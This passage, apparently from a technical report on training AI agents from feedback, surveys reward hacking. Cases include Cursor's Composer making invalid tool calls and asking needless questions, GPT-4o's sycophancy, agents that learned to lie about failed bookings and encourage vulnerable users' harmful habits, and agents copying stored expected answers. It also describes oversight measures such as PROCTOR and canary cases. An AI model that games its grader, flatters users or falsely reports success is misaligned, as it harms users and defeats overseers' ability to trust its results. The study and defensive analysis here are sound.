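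The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are good evidence that the training worked as intended but weaker evidence that users ended up with better software. The lower latency is a clear benefit if the answers are at least as good as before.

### Two reward hacks

During training, Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad reward without doing the work. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so those examples never earned a negative reward.

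Training can produce this behavior without any intent by the model, although Jackson and colleagues call it deliberate. Whenever a real attempt at a hard task failed, training made such attempts less likely. Broken calls were not penalized, so they could make up a growing share of the model's output. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as failures. The shop could make the same mistake by leaving out conversations that timed out or ended in a transfer, since the agent can influence both. A team should not discard runs because of anything the agent can cause.

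In the second hack, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it risked no penalty by asking a question instead. This hack was harder to recognise because users want such questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward function never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it hasn't published the change.

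This hack could also improve the first measure in Cursor's A/B test. In an invented example, 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the hard ones. If the agent attempts everything, users keep 80 of 100 edits, or 80%. If it answers every hard request with a question, they keep 72 of 80, or 90%. The rate rises by 10 points, but users keep eight fewer edits. Reports of the share of edits kept should therefore also include the number of edits per request.

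### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done are less likely to tolerate cheating, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report".

Cursor's two examples give this limited support. The company caught the second hack by watching the rate of edits, which a team could also do in simulation. It doesn't explain how it found the first. A complaint works as a bug report only if it lowers the reward or somebody reads it. Users may well have complained about the broken tool calls, but Cursor's training system discarded the examples with those calls.

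Jackson and colleagues also reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is true by definition, but it assumes that the reward has no flaws for the model to exploit.

Live training removes one kind of cheating. Cassano said models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production. Real users are also good at exposing failures they can see and dislike, such as code that won't run, but much worse at exposing faults they can't see or that they enjoy. Both Meta and OpenAI have had trouble with behaviour that users liked.

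### Training for hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. New users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after the researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. But people who enjoy a chatbot will both give hearts and return, so the link doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back.

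With so few hearts, Meta couldn't simply reward the model when one arrived. The researchers trained a second model, called P[Love], to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10%. Then they trained three versions of a Llama chatbot. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

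| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with the first version | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, a rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The researchers' 95% interval is 19% to 37% for this gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are too narrow because the researchers treated every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to each version and one enthusiastic user may give many hearts. If the intervals were twice as wide, the one for the larger gain would still exclude zero, but the one for the smaller gain would not.

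According to the paper's introduction, the model kept its helpfulness and safety, but the table shows that both got worse. The researchers report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the score comes from a model that learned only which of two answers people prefer, which makes the score's zero point arbitrary. If the original version scores 0.25 higher, annotators would prefer its answer roughly 56% of the time.

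The goodbyes were the most visible hack. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a chat. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply to gibberish, turn after turn. But if these messages stayed twice as likely to receive a heart, increasing their share by two percentage points would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone the researchers describe. The biggest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

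Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which would be a worse side effect for a support agent. A refund agent that stopped asking whether the problem was solved would have shorter, friendlier conversations and miss more unsolved problems. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

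Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, P[Love]'s average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users, so Meta could use it to screen new versions. But none of those ten had been trained directly on hearts, and the correlation may weaken once a model is trained to raise its P[Love] score.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

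The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward probably favoured agreement. Other changes included the use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

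OpenAI had three opportunities to catch the problem before release. Its offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy. The A/B test also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so, like the new reward, it would favour flattery if users did. Finally, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results.

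The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This partly supports Cursor's argument, since OpenAI learned from three days of wide use what its tests had missed. But it found the problem only by releasing the model to all of ChatGPT's users, after a smaller group had approved of the same behaviour.

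In its first statement, reproduced in the developer forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use changes over time. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### Agents that learn whom to deceive

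Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation that such training can go much further. The researchers repeatedly trained small, safety-trained models on conversations that users, played by other language models, had rated highly or poorly.

In one experiment, which resembles the shop's refund problem, a user asks the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. When the agent admitted the failure, users tended to rate it badly. After training, the agent claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The conversation ended before the user could arrive at the airport without a ticket, so the agent wasn't penalized for lying.

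In another experiment, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit. It learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, behaving normally with everyone else. A team that read 200 random conversations would see about four with these vulnerable users, and the average ratings would look fine.

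The remedies helped only in part. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy experiment, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking experiment, this stopped the agent from lying about successful bookings, but it discouraged users from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no difference between the original and manipulative models.

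The weakness of this work is that language models, rather than real users, gave the ratings, and the researchers admit that some situations are unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that training can teach a model to find and exploit vulnerable users if such users exist and reveal themselves, but not how common such users are. *Who's in Charge?* gives some evidence on this. Its classifier found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 real conversations, and a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076%, most often because the model validated what the user already believed. The study doesn't show that training on ratings caused this risk, but it suggests that vulnerable people are recognisable from their messages, as Williams and colleagues assumed.

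### Learning from live use in 2026

Despite these warnings, researchers have continued to develop methods for training on live use. *Position* (2026) argues that companies give up performance indefinitely if they ignore the feedback that deployed systems receive and let people decide when to update. This argument assumes a reward that accurately measures the system's performance. For an agent that talks to people, obtaining such a reward is the main difficulty.

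Much of the new work tries to get more information out of each reaction. A reward at the end of a long run doesn't show which step was wrong. Cursor, for example, observes that one call to a nonexistent tool hardly changes the final reward when the run has hundreds of valid calls. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how it changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. It then trains the model to assign those probabilities without the hint.

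Zhang and colleagues use the customer's next message in the same way, after a stage of training on purchases. With both stages, the agent ranked the purchased product first in 42.1% of test sessions, up from 26.8%. According to an LLM judge, 60.2% of replies dealt with the customer's objection, up from 54.7%. The tests used stored conversations, so no customer saw the new answers, and ranking a better product first counted as a mistake if the customer hadn't bought it.

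The labels are also less direct than "user feedback" suggests. In about two-thirds of the examples, the customer had added a requirement without criticising anything, and a model decided that the agent should have guessed it. The same model judged the final answers.

The judge's acceptance of the retrained agent's answer in the same-day delivery case is doubtful. The agent suggested sets from two of the brands that had been due to arrive the next day and assured the customer that everything supported fast delivery. These may have been different products from the earlier ones, but the published example contains no delivery record that would show whether they were.

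*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to personal agents, which learn from their owner's corrections, repeated questions and explicit feedback. This could make an agent much more useful to its owner. It could also make flattery harder to detect, because the agent learns one person's weaknesses and no other users see the result. Williams and colleagues expected the problems they found to get worse if each user had a separate model.

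*MIMESIS* (2026) has the agent practise on a learned simulation of users, which avoids exposing real people to a model in training. The simulator can repeat a task as often as necessary, so GRPO works again. It also produces a user's unspoken thoughts, which *MIMESIS* turns into coaching notes for the agent. But the agent may learn to please the simulator in ways that wouldn't work on people, and Cursor turned to real users to avoid this kind of error.

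For the shop, reactions are most useful for choosing which runs to read. If the shop trains on them, it should reward the agent for a happy customer only when the payment check also passes. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for Meta, with hearts counting only if the answer is also helpful. The shop should also wait until customers have had time to notice a missing refund. This wait conflicts with the need for fresh data. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but a customer expecting a refund may take two weeks, and by then the shop may be running a different version of the agent.

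## How optimisation exploits a grader's mistakes

The shop's judge passes 30% of the runs that people mark as failures, and a customer may thank the agent for a refund that never arrives. Some of these mistakes only slow the improvement loop, while others lead the optimiser to a worse agent with a higher score.

### The gap between score and task success

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi defines the gap as the agent's average score minus its average task success. In the earlier refund example, the gap was 4 points for the current agent and 14 for version B.

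A gap that is the same for every version does no harm, but a judge with no gap on average can still mislead. Suppose three prompts deserve 60, 70 and 65 points out of 100, and two judges score them (figures invented):

| Prompt | Deserved score | Judge that adds 20 every time | Judge that is right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 65 |
| C | 65 | 85 | 60 |

One judge's constant error of 20 points doesn't change the ranking, so the optimiser picks B, the best option. The other judge's errors of +10, −5 and −5 average zero, but the optimiser picks A, the worst of the three, because its score is the one raised by 10 points.

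A rising grader score with falling task success is the clearest sign of an exploit. But some exploits raise the score without changing task success, so a team that only watches for a decline will miss them.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose the judge made its mistakes at random. A bad run would sometimes pass, but the agent couldn't do anything to make that more likely. Over thousands of runs, training would still move towards good behaviour, because it would earn more passes than bad behaviour.

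Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task. Let b be the share of the model's answers to a task that are bad, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-pass rate. In the simplest version of their model, b changes during training at the rate

db/dt = −η × (s − f)/σ × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except s − f is positive, so s − f alone decides the direction. If the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones, the bad answers die out. If it passes both equally often, the model learns nothing, and if it passes bad answers more often, the model gets steadily worse.

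For the shop's judge, s − f is 0.92 − 0.30, or 0.62. If a quarter of the agent's answers to a task are bad, then by the formula the agent learns about 63% as fast as it would with a perfect judge. If the judge's errors are random, the shop would therefore need more training to reach the same result. The model also has to give a good answer at least sometimes, because training can't reinforce answers it never gives.

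Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random grading errors affect training. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using test results as the reward, and reversed the results for a random share of the tasks, making a new random choice each time a task came up. Training with correct results raised the average test score from 48.7% to 89.0%. Reversing 20% of the results lowered the final score by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. At 40% and above, the losses were substantial. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss may be larger than the measured one.

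Part of this tolerance comes from the way the researchers added the errors. They reversed the results of all attempts at a task together, which teaches the model the opposite of the right lesson. If this happens on 20% of tasks, the reversed lessons cancel out an equal number of correct ones, and 60% of the signal remains. When the researchers instead reversed results for single attempts or single tests, a 10% error rate lowered the score at the final check by 2 to 3 points, though they ran each of these settings only twice.

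A prompt search is less forgiving than training. It averages over far fewer runs, so random errors can easily decide which prompt wins.

### What consistent errors do

A consistent error depends on what the agent does. Suppose the judge passes a failed run whenever the agent writes "your bank will confirm the payment", and this sentence appears in 30% of failed runs. When the shop checks the judge, it measures a false-pass rate of 0.30, the same as with random errors. But the agent can raise its score by writing the sentence every time. Once it does, the judge passes all failed runs but only 92% of good ones, so s − f falls below zero.

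Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors of both kinds into a grader of arithmetic problems, where software knows the right answer. With an accurate grader, their two small models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. The table shows what happened with each kind of error:

| Error built into the grader | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
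| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Rejecting good answers did less lasting harm than accepting bad ones, because the model could find another way to answer correctly. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that stopped the language-identification software from classifying its answers as English. Both models went on to solve the maths problems correctly, but their answers would not suit a shop with English-speaking customers.

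The two keywords had different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answers. It put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working. With "python", it imitated a computer program and made up the output, so rewarding that keyword trained it to stop doing the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with other phrases. When they rewarded a phrase that was common before training, accuracy collapsed if the phrase had usually appeared in wrong answers, but only levelled off if it had usually appeared in right ones.

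A grader's error rate before training didn't predict how much it harmed the model. One grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Another accepted them only on one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. It still produced worse models, probably because it taught them to aim consistently too high or too low. A team that picks the grader with the lowest false-pass rate on old runs could therefore pick the more harmful one. However, the researchers wrote these errors into a simple task, and a real grader's mistakes are harder to describe and may interact.

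### When more optimisation makes the agent worse

Even when a grader makes a consistent error, optimisation often helps at first because there are still real improvements to find. When these run out, exploiting the grader's mistakes becomes the easier way to gain points. The score then keeps rising while task success peaks and falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies this overoptimisation curve in models optimised against a learned reward model.

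Wahi reproduces the curve with an imaginary model that has only five possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scorer is nearly right about the common answers and badly wrong about the two rare ones. If the system draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score, these numbers give the following averages:

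| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With 8 draws, the system returns the best answer, c, more than half the time. With 64, it draws d or e 93% of the time and returns one of them instead. The score rises with the number of draws, so nobody could tell from the score that stopping at 8 was best.

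Quality can also fall from the start, as it does in a second version where the scorer greatly overrates a, the most common answer. Drawing two answers instead of one then lowers quality from 0.31 to 0.18. Wahi also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality can improve throughout or fall and then recover, depending on the scorer's errors.

### Why a small change isn't always a safe one

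How far an optimisation method can move the agent from its starting point may not be a reliable measure of its risk. Editing a sentence in a prompt, for example, may not be safer than training.

Wahi measures the distance as the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of outputs, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they become more different. A small distance limits the damage, because if the grader's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving a distance d can change the gap by at most M√(d/2). If scores and true quality are both between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, so a distance of 0.02 can widen the gap by at most 0.2.

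But moving further doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation. In Wahi's counterexample, a model gives three worthless answers equally often, and the grader mistakenly awards a point to one of them. One method can only make an unrewarded answer more common, and raises its share from 33% to 70%. Another can only raise the rewarded answer's share from 33% to 40%. The first method moves the model more than 20 times as far (0.280 compared with 0.013) but lowers the score. The second exploits the grader, because it raises the score even though every answer is still worthless.

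Wahi's example with five answers leads to the same conclusion. It models training with one formula and prompt editing with a more restricted one. When the scorer overrated the rare answers, the restriction helped, and true quality ended at 0.60 for the prompt-editing formula, compared with 0.40 for the training formula and 0.10 for selection. When the scorer overrated the common answer a, the prompt-editing formula lowered true quality to 0.04. These final values depend on how far Wahi let each method optimise, and real prompts may behave differently from the formula.

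For the shop, the choice of method matters less than which messages the judge misgrades. If the agent already makes vague promises in many conversations and the judge scores them highly, one new sentence in the prompt could put them in every conversation. If the judge's worst mistake is overrating a message that the agent almost never writes, a modest prompt edit may never produce that message, but choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts probably would.

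### Four cases from contract and code review

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's report on his own prompt-optimisation loops, describes four cases in which the score rose or the agent changed for the wrong reason.

In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanation of a contract fault with a human reviewer's, and it favoured explanations that used certain standard terms. The optimiser edited the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed opening full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified faults no more precisely than before. The optimiser found the judge's preference without being directed to it, by keeping edits that raised the score.

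The size of this jump is uncertain. Wahi scored explanations this way in sets of at most 19 cases. In a set that small, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15 cases. If both figures come from one such set, they must be based on different numbers of cases, and the report doesn't explain why.

Another optimisation loop was tuning the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the software that read its output silently filled in a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder prompt as the winner. A person found the problem later.

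A judge that scores too generously can be less accurate than a grader that gives every program a 3. If people give three programs 1, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.67 points on average. Giving each program a 3 would be off by only 1. A grader can also penalise a good edit. When one new prompt made an agent return its correct findings as a list, the scoring program crashed because it was written for another format, which could give good work a score of zero.

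The conversion program that mislabelled contracts also caused damage to the agent's prompt. It marked a contract as compliant although the contract lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. To prevent more reports like this, the optimiser deleted the rules about tax clauses from the prompt.

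In the last case, the agents themselves found the shortcut. They could read a workspace that stored old test results, including the expected answers. One agent noted the answer for its current case in its reasoning and added, "We will output this exact string." Agents with access to the files passed all 47 contract cases. Without the files or any tools, agents with the same instructions passed 68.1%. Agents with access also passed every case in five other sets. Without files or tools, pass rates across all six sets ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

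A better judge would have prevented only the trick with the standard terms. The empty prompt won because of a default value in ordinary software. A more accurate judge would still have followed the wrong label, and any judge would accept the expected answer from an agent that had copied it.

### Predicting which mistake a model will exploit

A judge may have many flaws, and a team can't fix them all before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a team can predict which one a model will exploit first. Their idea is that training can only reinforce a trick if the model tries it and the judge rewards it. They call the product of the two rates exposure:

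exposure = how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the shop samples its agent's runs and finds three bad habits (figures invented):

| Habit | Share of runs | Judge passes it | Rewarded per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a manager approved the decision | 0.2% | 90% | 18 |
| Cites a policy clause that doesn't apply | 3% | 40% | 120 |
| Transfers a simple case to staff | 6% | 5% | 30 |

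The wrong clauses have the highest exposure, at 3% × 40% = 1.2%, or 120 rewarded runs in 10,000. Training would make this habit more common, and it would then earn even more rewards. Someone would overlook this if they looked only at the judge, where the false claims of approval seem most worrying, or only at the agent, where the transfers do.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on mathematics problems. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared the model's answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept a lone bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The experiment covered 14 such patterns and seven judges:

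1. Measure how often each judge accepts each pattern on 471 problems.
2. Plant the patterns in the model by replacing some of its training examples, so that it produces each pattern at a low, medium or high rate.
3. Sample 4,000 answers from the model to measure how often it really produces each pattern, and record the exposures.
4. Train for 300 steps, with 256 answers per step, and see which pattern takes over first. A pattern counts as exploited if wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepts rise by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

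Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of the judge's acceptance rate and the model's own rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of the 12 runs and the highest model rate in 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest value on neither rate.

Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. This suggests that a pattern takes hold after a fairly stable number of rewards, which was between 234 and 804 in these runs. No pattern took hold if its exposure led to fewer than about two rewarded answers per step.

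A more accurate judge didn't give better protection. One of the seven judges was made by training another specifically for grading. This raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised how often it accepted a lone bracket as an answer, from 13% to 63%. Models exploited the trained judge in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original. Ordinary answers hardly ever consist of a bracket, so testing accuracy on them can't detect this flaw.

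All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a pass is worth more when passes are rare. In a group of eight, a pass is worth about 2.5 units if it is the only one, but only 0.5 if six of the eight pass. On a hard problem, an answer that fools the judge is therefore often the most rewarded in the group. The shop's agent would be most likely to learn such tricks on the claims that are hardest for it to settle.

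Six further runs tested exposure more directly. The researchers planted only two patterns in each model and chose them so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. In two of these runs, for example, the judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time and the other 61%, but the model produced the second several times as often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six runs, and the researchers had recorded their predictions beforehand. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure was right in three. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, but another pattern sometimes took over later because the judge accepted it more readily.

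The main weakness is that the researchers planted the patterns. Before planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, this rate would have produced less than 0.03 rewarded answers per step, about 70 times too few. No exploitation occurred in the three control runs without planted patterns. The experiment therefore shows which known pattern prevails once a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems already produces it, but not how often exploitation arises naturally. An audit of this kind also can't include a trick that nobody has thought of.

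### Training with ordinary, imperfect judges

The judges in that experiment compared each answer with a known result, but an agent like the shop's has to be graded against a rubric. Lyu and colleagues describe *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) put known biases into rubric judges and recorded how soon the model found each one and how quickly the exploitation then grew. The study shows that models can find such biases during training, but not how often an ordinary judge has one that matters.

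*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question because it used ordinary LLM judges, without adding errors to them or planting tricks in the models. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 judges to apply the rubrics. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as the reference for measuring each judge's agreement and also scored the trained models.

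Cheap judges often worked well. Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models trained with Gemma scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and gained 95% of the available improvement. But the researchers chose Gemma after seeing these results. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, a rule that a team could apply in advance, captured 82% of the improvement on average but only 46% on the broader set of medical questions.

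Agreement with the reference didn't reliably identify the best judge. Agreement here is the F1 score, which is 1 if a judge finds exactly the rubric items that the reference considers met. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best models, while training with Qwen3 8B made the model worse. One possible reason is that Qwen3 8B was judging a copy of itself and may have missed the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The judge with the lowest agreement of those reported, LFM2 24B at 0.54, also made the smallest model worse.

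These results are less reassuring than the paper's title suggests, because other LLM judges scored the trained models. If a model learned a trick that fools all the judges, including the one used in training, its score would rise both in training and in the final test. Two human experts found no errors in 50 of Claude's verdicts, but all 50 concerned medical criteria, and a check that small could miss a rare flaw.

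The experiments seem to disagree about how much error training can tolerate, but they tested different errors:

| Work | Errors in the grader | How the researchers measured success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Random, drawn again each time | Program tests | Small average losses up to 30% error |
| Egashira and colleagues | Random errors and fixed rules | Exact answers | Delay, early levelling off or collapse |
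| Lyu and colleagues | Real judges' flaws, with matching tricks planted in the model | Exact answers | Exploitation in 12 of 33 runs with planted tricks |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Real judges' ordinary mistakes | Three other LLM judges | Several cheap judges worked well, a few did harm |

The good results with cheap judges fit the control runs in which Lyu and colleagues planted nothing. A flaw in the judge does little harm if the model rarely triggers it. But tricks have few chances to appear when models are small and training runs are short. Cursor's Composer, which was trained far more heavily and on real users, learned to avoid bad rewards by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions, although nobody had planted either behaviour.

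## Testing a change before and during release

An optimiser keeps an edit because it raised the score, so the shop can't use the same score to prove that the edit is good. Before releasing a new version to all of its customers, the shop needs to check it with tests that the optimiser hasn't used.

### The order of the tests

The cheapest test should come first, since every bad edit it removes saves the cost of the later ones.

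| Test | Main cost | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks on the edit | Almost nothing | Broken formats, oversized edits, forbidden instructions | Well-formed edits that make the agent worse |
| Replay of past runs | Computing time | Edits that miss their target or break cases that used to pass | Lessons that fit only the replayed cases |
| Holdout set | Computing time and human labels | Gains that don't carry over to other cases | Small losses, and tricks that fool the grader |
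| Small share of live traffic | Harm to a few customers | Crashes, large drops, reactions that no simulation predicted | Rare faults and slow harm |
| Full release with a way back | Harm to anyone the fault reaches | Rare and slow faults | Damage done before the team notices |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, recommend fixing the pass conditions before the optimiser starts, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a promising candidate. They also treat "not run" as a separate result that never counts as a pass. In one of their tests, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts, so a report that dropped those would describe only the other 39. The paper doesn't show that its procedure leads to better releases.

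### Fixed checks and the PROCTOR design

Wahi designed a system called PROCTOR in response to the failures in his contract and code reviews. It divides prompt optimisation among four components, and none of them can both write a change and apply it:

- The Orchestrator runs the tests, stores the files and applies approved edits. It is the only component with tools.
- The Critic reads the failed cases and names a cause, but may not write prompt text.
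- The Optimizer drafts an edit from that diagnosis and can't test it.
- The Teacher, also a language model, reviews the draft as text.

Each draft goes through three checks:

1. Software rejects a draft that adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions (five if the Critic has called for a restructuring). It also rejects text that tells the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services, and any edit that breaks the prompt or changes its promised output format.
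2. The Teacher judges whether the edit would help with other cases and whether the agent could carry it out.
3. The Orchestrator applies the edit and reruns the training cases. It keeps the edit only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection by the software. The Optimizer receives the reason for the rejection and may try up to three times, after which the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

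The limit on examples is the strictest because an agent can copy an example. The Teacher also looks for stretches of about ten words taken from a training case, which ordinary software could find more reliably. Rules that contain numbers are harder to assess. A 30-day limit taken from the shop's policy stays correct if the team replaces every test case, but a 27-day limit guessed from failed cases does not. The shop could require the optimiser to cite the policy clause behind each new rule.

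Whether an instruction works can depend on its position. Four of Wahi's cases timed out because the agent kept trying to open files without the tools to do so. An instruction to stop, placed at the end of a section, fixed two. Nearly the same instruction at the top of the section, marked as overriding the other instructions, fixed all four.

Drafting and reviewing an edit costs far less than testing it. In a run with 100 cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million. At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier, that is 3 cents compared with $90.

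### What PROCTOR stopped and what it can't stop

Over about fifty iterations on ten test suites, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions:

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | One suite dropped from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| Edit told the agent to use tools | 3 | Instructions to read files or run commands |
| Too many examples | 2 | The draft exceeded the limit of one |
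| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 | The empty prompt that had improved a judge's score |
| Canary case passed | 1 | An agent had copied a stored answer |

Nine of these are clear successes, namely the six falls in the pass rate and the three tool instructions. Two drafts had too many examples because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three and the software allowed one. The placeholder is a doubtful entry because a person, not the software, caught that prompt.

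Rerunning the cases caught all six edits that lowered the pass rate, each of which had passed both the software checks and the Teacher's review. On the 100-case run, none of the checks rejected any edits.

The 13 events show that the checks sometimes stopped an edit, but not how many bad edits got through. They also don't show how much better the final agents were, because the study had no comparison arm. Wahi leaves the results against a control optimiser to a companion paper.

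Wahi admits several gaps. The Teacher is an LLM judge reading text written to persuade it, so a draft it accepts on the third attempt may suit the Teacher better without being a better draft. The scan for tool instructions finds only the phrasings on its list. No fixed check corrects a judge that ranks a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal contract term. The rule for keeping edits accepts any edit that matches or beats the old pass rate, which an edit with no effect will do at least half the time.

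### Canary cases

A canary case is a test that no agent can pass honestly, so a pass reveals a leak or cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. One of his 47 contract cases mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, and the agents that had found the stored answers passed it. He now plants such a case in each suite, and a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result.

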